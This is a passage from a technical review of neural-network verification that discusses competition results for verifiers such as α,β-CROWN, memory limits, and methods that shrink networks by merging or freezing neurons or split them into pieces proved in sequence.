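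The 94% depends heavily on which queries people chose to include. Almost a third of the queries concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN settled all of those. Its developers proposed seven of the 24 sets. In three of the seven, they removed the queries that plain CROWN or a similar method could already prove, which makes the share settled lower than it would be for randomly chosen images. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing verifiers on the same queries than for estimating how often verification would succeed on a new network.

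Progress over time is clearest on ACAS Xu. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 queries within the time limit, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of the proofs.

More teams now attempt the difficult benchmark sets, but the networks in them have not grown recently. Kaulen and colleagues list 16 sets in the main track of the 2025 competition and nine in a secondary track, for sets that fewer than half of the participants had voted for. Seven of those nine moved to the main track in 2026. The 2026 overview repeats the network sizes from 2025, and the largest network in both is VGG16, an image classifier that entered the competition in 2022.

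### Parameters, varying inputs and allowed changes

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results for 12 sets, ordered by the number of inputs that can vary. For images, each colour value of each pixel is one input, and a change of 1/255 is one step on the usual brightness scale.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Allowed change | Settled (proofs, counterexamples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks (artificial) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | each from −2 to 2 | 100% (20, 12) |
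| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of encounter conditions | 100% (139, 47) |
| Image generator joined to a distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | small ranges | 95% (8, 12) |
| Drone controller with stability condition | 275 | 6 | regions of the drone's states | 100% (68, 12) |
| Collins remaining-life estimator | 60,000 to 262,000 | 2 to 16 of 400 to 800 in robustness queries | 5% to 40% | 100% (45, 17) |
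| Power-grid predictor | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | not stated | 99% (62, 6) |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 1/255 | 62% (123, 0) |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | not stated | 80% (127, 33) |
| YOLO object detector, simplified | unclear | 8,112 | not stated | 92% (66, 0) |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | not stated | 89% (139, 38) |
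| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 1 to 15 | 80% (0, 36) |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | not stated | 100% (18, 0) |

Some of the published sizes need correcting. For YOLO, both the 2025 and the 2026 overview list 22,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 inputs. But the set contains only one network, so it cannot have a range of sizes, and that network takes a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 inputs. The entry closely resembles the one for a set of database and video-streaming networks, which lists 33,000 to 37 million parameters and the same input range. Someone probably copied that row and didn't finish editing it. The TinyImageNet entry is also doubtful. Its 9,408 inputs correspond to colour images of 56 by 56 pixels, but the set's description gives 64 by 64, or 12,288 inputs.

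VGG16's perfect score comes from only 18 queries, which range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The published description doesn't give the size of the changes or the number of queries of each kind. A change to one pixel is a very small disturbance for such a network. VGG16's filters cover 3 by 3 pixels, so in the first layer each filter responds to that pixel at no more than nine positions, and every other neuron keeps a fixed value. The effect spreads in later layers, but if the change is small, most neurons there remain decided. Each query also gets 20 minutes on average. Three other verifiers solved 15 or 16 of the 18, so several tools can solve most queries like these on VGG16.

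The vision transformers have about one two-thousandth as many parameters. A transformer relies on attention, a calculation that compares parts of the input with one another to decide how much weight each part gets. These networks are unusually shallow and narrow by design, with two or three layers and three attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation), to keep verification feasible. All 3,072 inputs can change at once, and each query has a 100-second limit. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70.

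Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but this result needs independent confirmation. The set's developers had removed images for which they could find counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the remaining queries may not expose an unsound verifier. ACT's perfect score is also surprising because it settled only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries.

A query also counts as settled when the verifier finds a counterexample. For the traffic-sign networks, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and no verifier produced a proof. All six queries on a Collins Aerospace network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs also ended in counterexamples. Counterexamples are useful to engineers, but finding one bad input is much easier than proving that there are none.

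### Undecided neurons

A verifier loses precision at each undecided neuron and may have to split the problem there. A program called Relusplitter isolates this cause of failure. It rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more undecided neurons. A small example shows that this is possible. If y lies between 1 and 3, a ReLU applied to y is decided and leaves it unchanged. The expression

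2 + ReLU(y − 2) − ReLU(2 − y)

also equals y, but both of its ReLUs are undecided. The function is the same, yet the verifier now has two neurons to enclose between straight lines or split into cases.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 queries in the Relusplitter set, where the rewritten networks get three times the time limit of the originals. PyRAT settled 78%, although it had settled every query in the ordinary ACAS Xu set. The comparison is only indirect, because the Relusplitter set also includes image classifiers.

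Wider networks can have the same problem. Another set of queries uses six image classifiers that their developer had trained to make robustness easier to prove. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image to check 10,000 test images on each network, and it ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the share of timeouts rose from 6.6% to 14.3% when the network used for pixel changes of up to 2/255 was made wider.

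Verifier timeouts can lower a published robustness figure. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proves robustness. The wider network classified more images correctly (85.4% against 83.5%), but its certified accuracy fell from 66.0% to 60.3%. Because the verifier timed out much more often on the wider network, part of the fall may be due to the verifier rather than the network.

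A larger allowed change does not always make verification harder either, if the developer trained the network for it. For changes of up to 8/255, four times as large, the normal and wide networks each timed out on only 1.3% of images. Training for the larger change probably left fewer neurons undecided. It also reduced accuracy to about 57%.

The traffic-sign networks have a more severe version of the problem. They use a sign function instead of ReLU, and it jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Narrowing a ReLU's input range around zero also narrows its output range, but a sign neuron's output range still runs from −1 to 1 however narrow the input range is. This may be one reason nobody proved anything about these networks.

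### The number of inputs that vary

When only a few inputs vary, a verifier can split their ranges into small boxes, and the size of the network matters much less. Five verifiers settled all 32 queries about the lattice networks, which have two inputs and up to 67 million parameters. Many of those parameters are zeros, because the developer had to rearrange the networks into a standard form. Nine verifiers settled all 60 queries about the taxiing controller with a built-in image generator, which has four inputs and 203,000 parameters. This method is useless for photographs, because halving the range of each input once gives four boxes for two inputs but 2³⁰⁷² boxes for a CIFAR picture.

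The listed number of inputs can overstate how hard a network is to verify. One set of 72 queries concerns a digit classifier combined with a network that distorts pictures. The overview lists 792 inputs for this set, but 784 of them are the pixels of a fixed picture, so only the eight numbers that control the distortion vary. α,β-CROWN and five other verifiers settled all 72 queries.

The size of the input changes also matters. MetaRoom, a set of 100 verification queries for indoor robots, lets all 5,376 inputs vary, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the queries. The input ranges come from moving or turning the camera, but a typical movement is a hundredth of a millimetre and a typical rotation is 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera shakes far more than that, so the proofs, though valid, do not show that the classifier tolerates normal camera motion.

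Even very small networks can be difficult to verify when a property covers a wide region. The drone controller in the table has only 275 parameters and six inputs, but its queries concern stability across regions of the drone's states. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 queries. The other verifiers each settled at most nine and proved no properties. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this set of queries, so it may suit their method particularly well.

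### Depth and functions other than ReLU

Bounds loosen with depth, even when a verifier uses CROWN instead of intervals. α,β-CROWN did not resolve 40 of the 200 queries on the two CIFAR-100 networks, which have 19 and 21 layers with weights. Depth is probably part of the reason, but we can't tell how much it contributes from the competition results, because these networks also have thousands of varying inputs and no benchmark set varies only depth.

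Attention causes similar losses even in shallow networks, which makes two transformer layers harder to bound than their size would suggest. It multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, then applies softmax, which uses exponentials and division to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. The verifier has to enclose each of these steps between linear bounds. A ReLU is exactly linear once the sign of its input is fixed, so a small enough input range causes no loss. A product or an exponential is curved over every range, so some gap between the bounds always remains. Splitting on the signs of ReLUs must eventually end, but splitting the range of a curved function can go on indefinitely.

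### GPU memory

Memory limits verification differently, because a query can fail before the verifier computes any bounds. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to relax this limit by dividing the data between two GPUs, using two methods adapted from the training of large networks.

In fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU permanently stores only its share of every weight matrix. Just before computing a layer, each GPU assembles the full matrix, uses it, and then deletes the part that belongs to the other GPU. The arithmetic is the same as on a single GPU, and the bounds were identical to the last digit. For networks with four or eight layers of at least 4,096 neurons, peak memory fell by 34% to 39%, with the largest drop from 16.7 GB to 10.2 GB. With 1,024 neurons per layer or fewer, the extra communication cancelled the benefit.

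Peak memory does not halve, because CROWN also has to store the coefficients of the expressions that it carries backwards through the network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a rough formula for a network with d layers of h neurons each. If C coefficient matrices are in memory at the same time, then

memory on one GPU ≈ (d + C)h²

memory on each of P GPUs ≈ (d/P + 1 + C)h²

The added 1 accounts for the current layer's full weight matrix. With eight layers and C = 2, the memory needed falls from 10h² to 7h² on two GPUs, and adding more GPUs could never bring it below 3h². The measured savings were larger than predicted because the formula leaves out overheads that also shrank. They still expect diminishing returns beyond two GPUs but have not tested this.

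Tensor parallelism divides both the calculation and the storage, so each GPU works with only half of the weights and coefficients. For a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this reduced peak memory per GPU from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB, which would fit on the competition's 24 GB GPU. The saved memory helps little in deeper networks, because there the method falls back on intervals, which made the bounds too wide to be very useful.

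Neither method addresses the main use of memory in branch and bound, which is the adjustable slope that α-CROWN stores for each neuron. α-CROWN needs a separate set of slopes for every case it processes at the same time. A digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights required about 1.5 GB for its slopes when the verifier processed 4,096 cases at once. Dividing the weights between two GPUs increased peak memory from 1,537 to 1,541 MB per GPU. The larger CIFAR-100 network has 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes. One of the vision transformers has only 0.3 MB of weights, but verifying it took about 1 GB of memory.

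The verifier can save memory by handling fewer cases at a time. With 512 cases at a time instead of 4,096, verifying the digit classifier took only 212 MB. But a hard query may still have millions of cases, so the verifier may run out of time instead of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin regard dividing the slopes between GPUs as the next step.

### Models at the scale now in use

Perception networks in current use are often much larger than the ones in these sets. The smallest model in the original 2020 vision-transformer paper has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters, over a thousand times as many as the competition's transformers. The object detector in the YOLO set is based on an older design, YOLOv2, but its developers replaced the main part with a much smaller network. The property to be verified is also fairly weak, because it requires only that at least one of the detector's boxes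 still identify the object after the input is changed.

VGG16 is a realistic size for an image classifier, and its 18 proofs show that bound propagation can run on a network this large. The proofs cover changes to individual pictures. None covers a range of weather, lighting or viewing positions, and the competition contains no such proof for any full-sized perception network.

Language models are larger still, commonly with billions of parameters. At four bytes per parameter, 7 billion parameters occupy 28 GB, which is more than the competition's GPU can hold even before the verifier stores coefficients or slopes. Several GPUs could share the weights, but the verifier would still have to bound dozens of attention layers in a row, and many queries already go unresolved with just two or three small ones.

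None of the 25 kinds of network in the competition's overview is a language model that generates text. The closest are sentence classifiers, which decide, for example, whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies the list. The verifier checks only the small network. The developers generated variations of each sentence with the same meaning and drew the smallest box around the resulting lists of 30 numbers. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples for the other 662. A counterexample is a point in the box, but the language model might not turn any sentence into that point. A proof covers only the small network's behavior inside the box, so it doesn't cover the language model or rewordings that fall outside the box.

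Early work on the language models themselves includes *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 preprint cited by Ladner and colleagues, in which the developers of the verifier NeuralSAT work towards bounds for large GPT-type models. Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. The verifier NNV includes a method based on conformal prediction, which uses a sample of the network's outputs to estimate a range that will contain a new output with a chosen probability. This method scales better to large networks and inputs, but the range can miss some outputs, so it does not prove a property for every input in the set.

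## Replacing the network with a smaller one that over-approximates it

Undecided neurons make a network hard to verify, so one remedy is to give the verifier a network with fewer neurons. The smaller network computes a different function, but a proof about it also holds for the original if its outputs provably cover the original's. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) presents the method that several later tools extend. The method merges neurons until only a few are left, then splits some of them again if the result is too coarse.

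### Sorting neurons by their effect

As in bound propagation, the first step is to turn the property into a claim about a single number, here that the output y never exceeds c. Extra neurons at the end of the network can also express an "or". Suppose a violation occurs whenever output y₂ exceeds y₁ or y₃. The sum

ReLU(y₂ − y₁) + ReLU(y₂ − y₃)

is above zero exactly in those cases, so the property becomes that this sum never exceeds 0.

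Let N be the original network and A the smaller one. If both have a single output, A over-approximates N when A(x) ≥ N(x) for every allowed input x. If a verifier then proves that A never exceeds a bound c on these inputs, N never exceeds c either.

Building such an A requires knowing whether raising a neuron's value raises or lowers the output. Many neurons do both, because they affect the output along several paths. The method copies these neurons and divides their outgoing connections among the copies. Each copy keeps all the incoming weights, so it has the original neuron's value, and the network still computes exactly the same function. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron with outgoing weights of 2 to a neuron that raises the output, 4 to one that lowers it, and −1 to another that raises it. One copy keeps only the weight 2, so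 raising that copy's value raises the output. The other keeps 4 and −1, so raising its value lowers the output along both connections.

The sorting starts at the output and works backwards because a neuron's effect depends on the neurons after it. Elboher and colleagues also separate positive from negative outgoing weights, which gives four kinds of neuron and up to four times as many neurons. An ACAS Xu network grows from 300 hidden neurons to as many as 1,200 before merging. Liu and colleagues later showed that two kinds are enough, which limits the growth to a factor of two. Every copy of an undecided neuron is also undecided, so the enlarged network can be harder to verify, as with Relusplitter.

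### Merging two neurons

Two neurons of the same kind in the same hidden layer can now become one. If both raise the output, the rule is:

- From each neuron in the previous layer, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two incoming weights. It also takes the larger offset.
- To each neuron in the next layer, its outgoing weight is the sum of the two original weights.

If both neurons lower the output, the merged neuron takes the smaller incoming weights and the smaller offset instead.

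In the first case, the merged neuron's value is at least as large as either original value, because larger weights multiply inputs that a previous ReLU has kept non-negative. Summing the outgoing weights then has the same effect as raising both original neurons' values to the merged value, so the output stays the same or increases. The same is true of any series of merges.

Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, use a network small enough to check by hand:

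N(x) = 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x)

The larger incoming weight is 10 and the outgoing weights add up to 7, so the merged network is

A(x) = 7·ReLU(10x)

For x = 20, N gives 680 and A gives 1,400.

The argument fails in the first hidden layer if the network's inputs can be negative. Suppose two neurons have incoming weights −1 and −4 and outgoing weights of 1. For the input −1, the original network gives 1 + 4 = 5. The merged neuron has incoming weight −1 and outgoing weight 2, so it gives only 2. An implementation can avoid this by subtracting the lower bound of each input's range, so that no input is negative, and adjusting the offsets to compensate. Elboher and colleagues state their lemma for every input, so the need for non-negative inputs is easy to overlook.

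If merging continues until no suitable pair remains, every hidden layer has at most four neurons, however wide it was at the start.

### Spurious counterexamples and refinement

A network this small is often too coarse. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and two hidden layers. They merge two pairs of neurons in the second hidden layer, then split one of the pairs again. For the input (3, 1), the three networks give:

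| Network | Output |
|---|---|
| Original | −6 |
| Partly refined (one pair merged) | 1 |
| Fully merged (two pairs merged) | 6 |

Any of the three networks is enough to show that the output for this input is below 10. Only the partly refined network and the original can show that it is below 3, and only the original can show that it is negative.

The property in the example is that the output never exceeds 14 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. For the fully merged network, the verifier finds the input (0, 1), which gives 16. The original network gives 9 for the same input, so this is a spurious counterexample, a violation in the abstraction that the original does not have. The whole procedure is a loop:

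1. Merge neurons to obtain a small network A.
2. Run the verifier on A. If it proves that A never exceeds c, the property holds for N as well.
3. If it finds a counterexample, run N on that input. If N also exceeds c, the property is false.
4. If N does not exceed c, split one or more merged neurons and return to step 2.

This loop is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a standard technique for verifying conventional software and circuits. It must end, because after enough splits every neuron is separate again and A computes the same function as N. The loop is therefore complete if its verifier is complete.

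Elboher and colleagues also use the spurious counterexample to choose which neuron to split off. They score each original neuron by multiplying the change in its incoming weight due to merging by the change in its value at that input. In their example, three neurons receive x₁ with weights 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has weight 4. At the spurious counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, each neuron's value equals its weight. The scores are therefore 3 × 3 = 9, 0 × 0 = 0 and 2 × 2 = 4, so the method separates the first neuron, which has the highest score.

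### How much of the network refinement restores

Merging neurons makes the network smaller but the approximation less precise. The refinement loop may therefore have to split neurons until it has nearly rebuilt the original network, and each failed verification attempt along the way adds to the running time.

The first evaluation gives some support to both sides. Elboher and colleagues combined merging with Marabou, a complete verifier, and checked two properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. With a limit of 20 hours per query, merging raised the number of solved queries from 35 to 58 out of 90. On queries that both versions solved, the median time fell from almost 18 hours to about 17 minutes. Yet the abstract networks that settled the queries averaged 385 neurons, including inputs and outputs, while the originals have 310. They were smaller only than the enlarged network, because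 many of its copied neurons stayed merged.

On 900 local robustness queries, the abstract networks were much smaller, averaging 104 neurons, and the median time fell from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds. But plain Marabou solved 893 of these queries, while the merging version solved only 805. The averages leave out the 95 queries that the merging version failed to solve, which are probably those where refinement went furthest. The queries also tolerated a loose over-approximation, because Elboher and colleagues chose inputs for which the best advisory scored much better than the second best, and asked only whether those two could change places.

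Liu and colleagues tested the same method under less favourable conditions, with 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries for each size of input change and a one-hour limit. They compared it with their own tool, NARv, which can also replace neurons with constants. The table gives the number of queries solved and the average number of hidden neurons in the abstract networks used to solve them. The original networks have 300 hidden neurons.

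| Largest input change | Merging only: solved | Merging only: hidden neurons | NARv: solved | NARv: hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 884 | 828 | 888 | 271 |
| 0.02 | 731 | 824 | 881 | 210 |
| 0.03 | 368 | 784 | 893 | 212 |
| 0.04 | 233 | 684 | 886 | 229 |

With merging only, the final network was more than twice as large as the original in every row, so the objection is correct for these queries. The decline from 828 to 684 hidden neurons is probably not an improvement, because the averages cover only solved queries, and fewer difficult queries were solved as the input change grew. A more cautious version stops merging as soon as some sample input violates the property. It solved more queries, up to 892, but its final networks were even larger, at 860 to 887 hidden neurons.

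NARv shrank the networks by 10% to 30%. The comparison does not include plain Marabou on these queries, so it shows that NARv is better than the older method but not better than verifying the original 300-neuron networks directly.

### Freezing neurons

Merging loses the most precision when two neurons have very different incoming weights. NARv therefore has a second operation, called Freeze, which replaces a neuron with a constant. Freeze uses limits on each neuron's value, computed over the allowed inputs. It sets a neuron that raises the output to its upper limit, and one that lowers the output to its lower limit. It then adds the constant's contribution to the next layer's offsets and removes the neuron. In a small example by Liu and colleagues, the original output is 5. Merging two neurons with incoming weights 1 and 4 raises it to 15, whereas freezing the first neuron, whose value lies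 between 0 and 2, raises it only to 7.

Freezing works best on a neuron with a narrow range. If a neuron is zero for all allowed inputs, freezing it loses no accuracy. At each step, NARv picks the neuron with the smallest estimated value, estimates how much accuracy each operation would lose, and applies the one that loses less.

The order in which NARv undoes these steps matters, because merges in neighbouring layers affect each other. If NARv merges the later layer first, it takes the larger of two weights and then adds the results. Merging the earlier layer first reverses these two operations, which can give a smaller number. NARv records which steps depend on which and reverses a step only when no remaining step depends on it, because otherwise the refined network might no longer over-approximate the original.

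Liu and colleagues compared NARv with plain verifiers on image classifiers, with a limit of 10 hours per query. On a digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons, they ran 25 queries for each size of pixel change. For changes up to 0.05, NARv with Marabou solved 20 and Marabou alone solved 7. For changes up to 0.02, both solved all 25, but Marabou alone was faster, averaging 60 seconds against 100. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 600 hidden neurons, NARv raised the number of queries solved, out of 48, from 16 to 34 with Marabou and from 1 to 21 with Planet, another complete verifier. The gains are largest on queries that are hard for the plain verifier, since building the abstraction can take longer than the proof when a query is easy.

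### Raising the limit along with the output

The small network with weights 10 and 1 illustrates the objection. Suppose x lies between 20 and 21 and the property is that the output never exceeds 800. The property holds because N's output is at most 714. But A's output is at least 1,400, so every input is a spurious counterexample, and the only possible refinement restores N.

Cohen and colleagues change the property as well as the network. Their tool, CEGARETTE, computes a lower bound l on the output of A and an upper bound u on the output of N. If l is larger than u, then A exceeds N by at least d = l − u for every allowed input, so proving that A never exceeds c + d is enough. In the example, d = 1,400 − 714 = 686, which raises the limit from 800 to 1,486. A reaches at most 1,470, so the proof now succeeds with a single hidden neuron.

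However, the calculation of d uses the fact that N never exceeds 714, which by itself proves that N never exceeds 800. In general, A's output is at least l, so it can stay within c + l − u only if u ≤ c, and in that case bound propagation on the original network has already proved the property. When l is not larger than u, the limit stays at c. The raised limit can therefore never prove a property that the bounds on N don't already prove.

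CEGARETTE still solved many more queries than the original merging method in three of the four comparisons. On ACAS Xu robustness queries with a two-hour limit, it solved 851 and the original method 397. On three digit classifiers with a three-day limit, it solved 576 queries instead of 396 for the network with 144 hidden neurons, 718 instead of 230 for the one with 320, and 529 instead of 595 for the one with 224. Cohen and colleagues attribute the gain to the changed property. Judging from the formula, better bounds on the original network seem to explain much of it, and one of their own tests supports this. When they replaced a more precise form of bound propagation with interval arithmetic, CEGARETTE solved only 397 ACAS Xu queries, the same number as the original method.

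The baseline is also uncertain. In the evaluation of residual reasoning, also from 2022, the original method solved 784 of 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries with the same time limit and processor model. Both papers appear to use the same queries, but neither explains the difference between 784 and 397.

### Reusing an earlier search

The loop may need many rounds, and residual reasoning is meant to reduce the computation in each one. Normally the verifier starts from scratch after every refinement, even though the new network is almost identical to the last one. Elboher and colleagues instead keep part of the earlier search.

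Suppose the abstraction merges two neurons that raise the output, and the verifier finds no violation in any case where the merged neuron is positive. When refinement splits it back into the original two, the verifier can skip every case in which both are positive. In those cases the merged neuron would also be positive, because its value is at least as large as either of theirs, and the merged network's output would be at least as high. The earlier search would therefore have found any violation. Once the verifier assumes that one of the two neurons is positive, it can set the other to zero without exploring the alternative.

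This shortcut is valid only where the two searches match. For example, the verifier must have made the same splits in the preceding layers in both searches, and it must already have fixed the neurons in later layers. Residual reasoning also requires modifying the verifier, whereas the basic loop can use any verifier that returns counterexamples.

On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit, residual reasoning reduced the number of timeouts from 125 to 102. It solved 28 queries that the original loop did not, but failed to solve 5 that the original loop did. The search visited an average of 5.6 states per query instead of 7.2, so there was little repeated work to avoid. The added bookkeeping took 82 seconds of the average 885-second running time.

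### Merging neurons that behave alike on data

Two neurons can have different weights and still behave almost identically on realistic inputs. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) looks for such neurons by running the network on a set of data points and recording every neuron's values. A clustering algorithm then groups neurons with similar values. From each group, DeepAbstract keeps the neuron closest to the centre, gives it the sum of the group's outgoing weights, and deletes the others.

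The resulting network's outputs stay close to the original's but can be higher or lower, so a proof about the smaller network does not automatically hold for the original. DeepAbstract computes bounds on the values of the smaller network's neurons, then widens them at every layer by the distance between each deleted neuron and the one that replaced it. Ashok and colleagues present a theorem that the widened bounds contain those the same verifier would compute for the original network.

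DeepAbstract's guarantee is unsound because it measures the distances between neurons only at the data points. For example, a network might have two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and output their difference, which equals x. If the only data point is 0, both neurons have the value 0, so the measured distance is 0. Merging them gives an outgoing weight of 1 − 1 = 0, so the computed output range is exactly 0, but the true range for x between −1 and 1 is −1 to 1. More data points make such a failure less likely but cannot rule it out, since the neurons may still differ between the points. A sound version would have to bound the difference between the neurons over the whole input set.

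The experiments still indicate how much of a network is redundant. Ashok and colleagues trained digit classifiers with six hidden layers and removed as many neurons as they could while losing at most 1% accuracy. They removed 5.7% of the neurons in the network with 50 per layer, 30% with 200, and 62% with 1,000.

Carrying results back to the original network was much more sensitive to the number of neurons removed. On a network with 1,800 hidden neurons, the verifier DeepPoly had found 197 of 200 images robust in 48 minutes. With 14.7% of the neurons removed, DeepAbstract carried back results for 195 images in 36 minutes. At 18.1% the number fell to 63, and at 19.4% to zero. DeepPoly still found the smaller network robust for 196 images at 19.4%, but the widened limits were too loose to carry any of those results back to the original.

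Engineers can avoid this step by deploying the small network itself, because a proof about it then applies directly to the component in use. DeepPoly timed out after an hour on the network with 1,000 neurons per layer, but finished on the reduced version in less than 21 minutes. The small network behaves slightly differently from the original, so the engineers have to test its accuracy again.

### Merging by bounds for one input region

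The verifier CORA replaces the measured distances with limits that hold for every input in the region under study. As *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes, CORA computes a range for each neuron in a layer and groups neurons with similar ranges. It then removes each group and adds the group's possible contributions to the next layer's offsets, which become intervals.

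Suppose two neurons have outputs from 1.0 to 1.2 and from 1.1 to 1.3, and feed the same neuron with weights 2 and −1. Their joint contribution lies between 2 × 1.0 − 1.3 = 0.7 and 2 × 1.2 − 1.1 = 1.3. CORA deletes both neurons and adds the interval from 0.7 to 1.3 to the receiving neuron's offset. For each input, the abstract network gives a set of possible outputs that contains the original network's output. The property holds if none of these sets contains a forbidden output.

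This resembles freezing, except that CORA keeps both ends of the range instead of only the end that raises the output. It therefore doesn't require the network to have a single output, and it doesn't copy neurons, which would enlarge the network before reducing it. The construction also works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, because it requires only bounds on their values.

Each abstraction is valid for only one input region, so checking robustness around 1,000 images takes 1,000 abstractions. This is practical because CORA computes the ranges with interval arithmetic one layer ahead. A wider region gives wider intervals and a looser merged network, so the network can't be shrunk as far before the proof fails.

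In their 2025 paper, Elboher and colleagues propose combining this abstraction with Marabou so that the result comes with a machine-checkable proof. They present this as work in progress and report no measurements, so the paper does not show whether the combination is faster than direct verification.

### When merging pays

Merging helps most when the property holds with a wide margin, as in the robustness queries that took a fraction of a second to resolve on an abstract network of about 100 neurons. If N's output comes close to c for some input, almost any loss of precision produces a spurious counterexample.

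Merging also requires redundancy. In the digit classifiers that Ashok and colleagues studied, layers four to six shrank to about 30 neurons each, whether they had started with 50 or 500. An ACAS Xu network has only 50 neurons per layer, so it has little to remove. ACAS Xu is therefore a rather poor test case for merging, though it is the most common one. Ashok and colleagues left it out of their experiments partly for that reason.

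Elboher, Liu, Cohen and their colleagues have evaluated sound merging only on networks with up to 600 hidden neurons, partly because of the kinds of layer in larger networks. Sorting neurons by their effect requires a function that never decreases as its input increases. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all meet this requirement, although Liu and colleagues have not tested the last two. Attention does not, because it multiplies values together, and raising one factor can raise or lower the product depending on the sign of the other.

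Convolutional layers can be rewritten as fully connected ones, but this greatly increases the number of weights. The first layer of VGG16 has 1,728 filter weights, while its fully connected form would have about 480 billion, nearly all of them zero. Merging neurons that take input from different parts of the image would also destroy the regular structure that makes convolutional layers efficient to compute.

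Direct verification has become much faster since these evaluations, which compare merging with Marabou, Planet or DeepPoly but not with α,β-CROWN. Their ACAS Xu time limits range from one to 20 hours, whereas the best tools in the 2026 competition needed less than two minutes per query. The queries differ, so the times are not directly comparable, but a method that is faster than Marabou may no longer be faster than the best available tool. Merging would help that tool only if the smaller network removed more cases than its looser bounds added.

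## Splitting the network into parts and proving them in sequence

Composition inside the network cuts it between layers and verifies the pieces one after another. Unlike merging, this keeps every neuron, but the verifier needs memory for only one piece at a time. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, which has used this method to prove properties of image classifiers with up to 110 layers. CoVeNN runs an existing verifier, either α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT, on each piece. NeuralSAT comes from the same group and took second place in the 2024 competition, according to *NeuralSAT* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer).

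### The rule for combining proofs

Suppose a cut divides a network N into earlier layers N₁ and later layers N₂, so that N(x) = N₂(N₁(x)). Let A be the set of allowed inputs, G the set of permitted outputs, and I a set of values at the cut. In the notation for contracts, the rule is:

from ⟨A, N₁, I⟩ and ⟨I, N₂, G⟩, conclude ⟨A, N₂ ∘ N₁, G⟩

Here N₂ ∘ N₁ means N₁ followed by N₂. The rule holds because N₁ maps every input in A to a value in I at the cut, and N₂ maps every value in I to an output in G. With more than one cut, the guarantee for each piece becomes the assumption for the next.

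The hard part is finding an I that contains everything N₁ can produce from A, yet is small enough that N₂'s output never leaves G. When the parts are separate components of a machine, Păsăreanu and colleagues regard finding suitable assumptions as the main challenge. Inside a network, bound propagation through N₁ always provides a valid candidate by giving a range for every neuron at the cut. These ranges form a box, which may not be small enough to keep N₂'s output within G.

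### What a box forgets

The network with two hidden neurons that served to compare bounding methods shows what a cut can cost. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), o = h₁ + h₂

If the cut comes after the hidden neurons, N₂ only adds h₁ and h₂. Each ranges from 0 to 2, so the best limit provable from the box is o ≤ 4. On the uncut network, CROWN proved o ≤ 3 and branch and bound proved o ≤ 2.

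Tighter ranges cannot fix this, because each neuron does reach both 0 and 2, although the two never reach 2 together. Adding h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 to I would fix it, but in a network this small, that condition is the property to be proved.

Cutting the network also discards the information branch and bound produced about the earlier layers. CoVeNN combines the cases for N₁ into one box before it starts on N₂, rather than following each case through to the output. This keeps memory use low because N₂ has one starting set instead of possibly thousands, but the box includes combinations of values that belong to none of the cases.

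### Where to cut

CoVeNN chooses the cuts automatically, according to four preferences:

- It cuts at the inputs of layers, because existing verifiers handle pieces with ordinary input and output shapes best.
- It looks for places where few values cross the cut, so that I has fewer dimensions.
- It prefers later cuts, which make the ranges in I more precise.
- It makes each piece as large as the underlying verifier can handle, so that it needs fewer cuts.

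These preferences suit some designs better than others. A residual network consists of blocks, each with a shortcut that carries values past some of its layers. A cut between blocks crosses only one set of values, but a cut inside a block must also include the values on the shortcut. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs the picture from it, so the code is a natural place to cut.

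### Tightening the ranges

The first box is usually too large. CoVeNN therefore looks for a smaller one that is still valid:

1. Compute a range for every neuron at each cut, using bound propagation. Try to prove the property for the last piece from these ranges, and stop if this succeeds.
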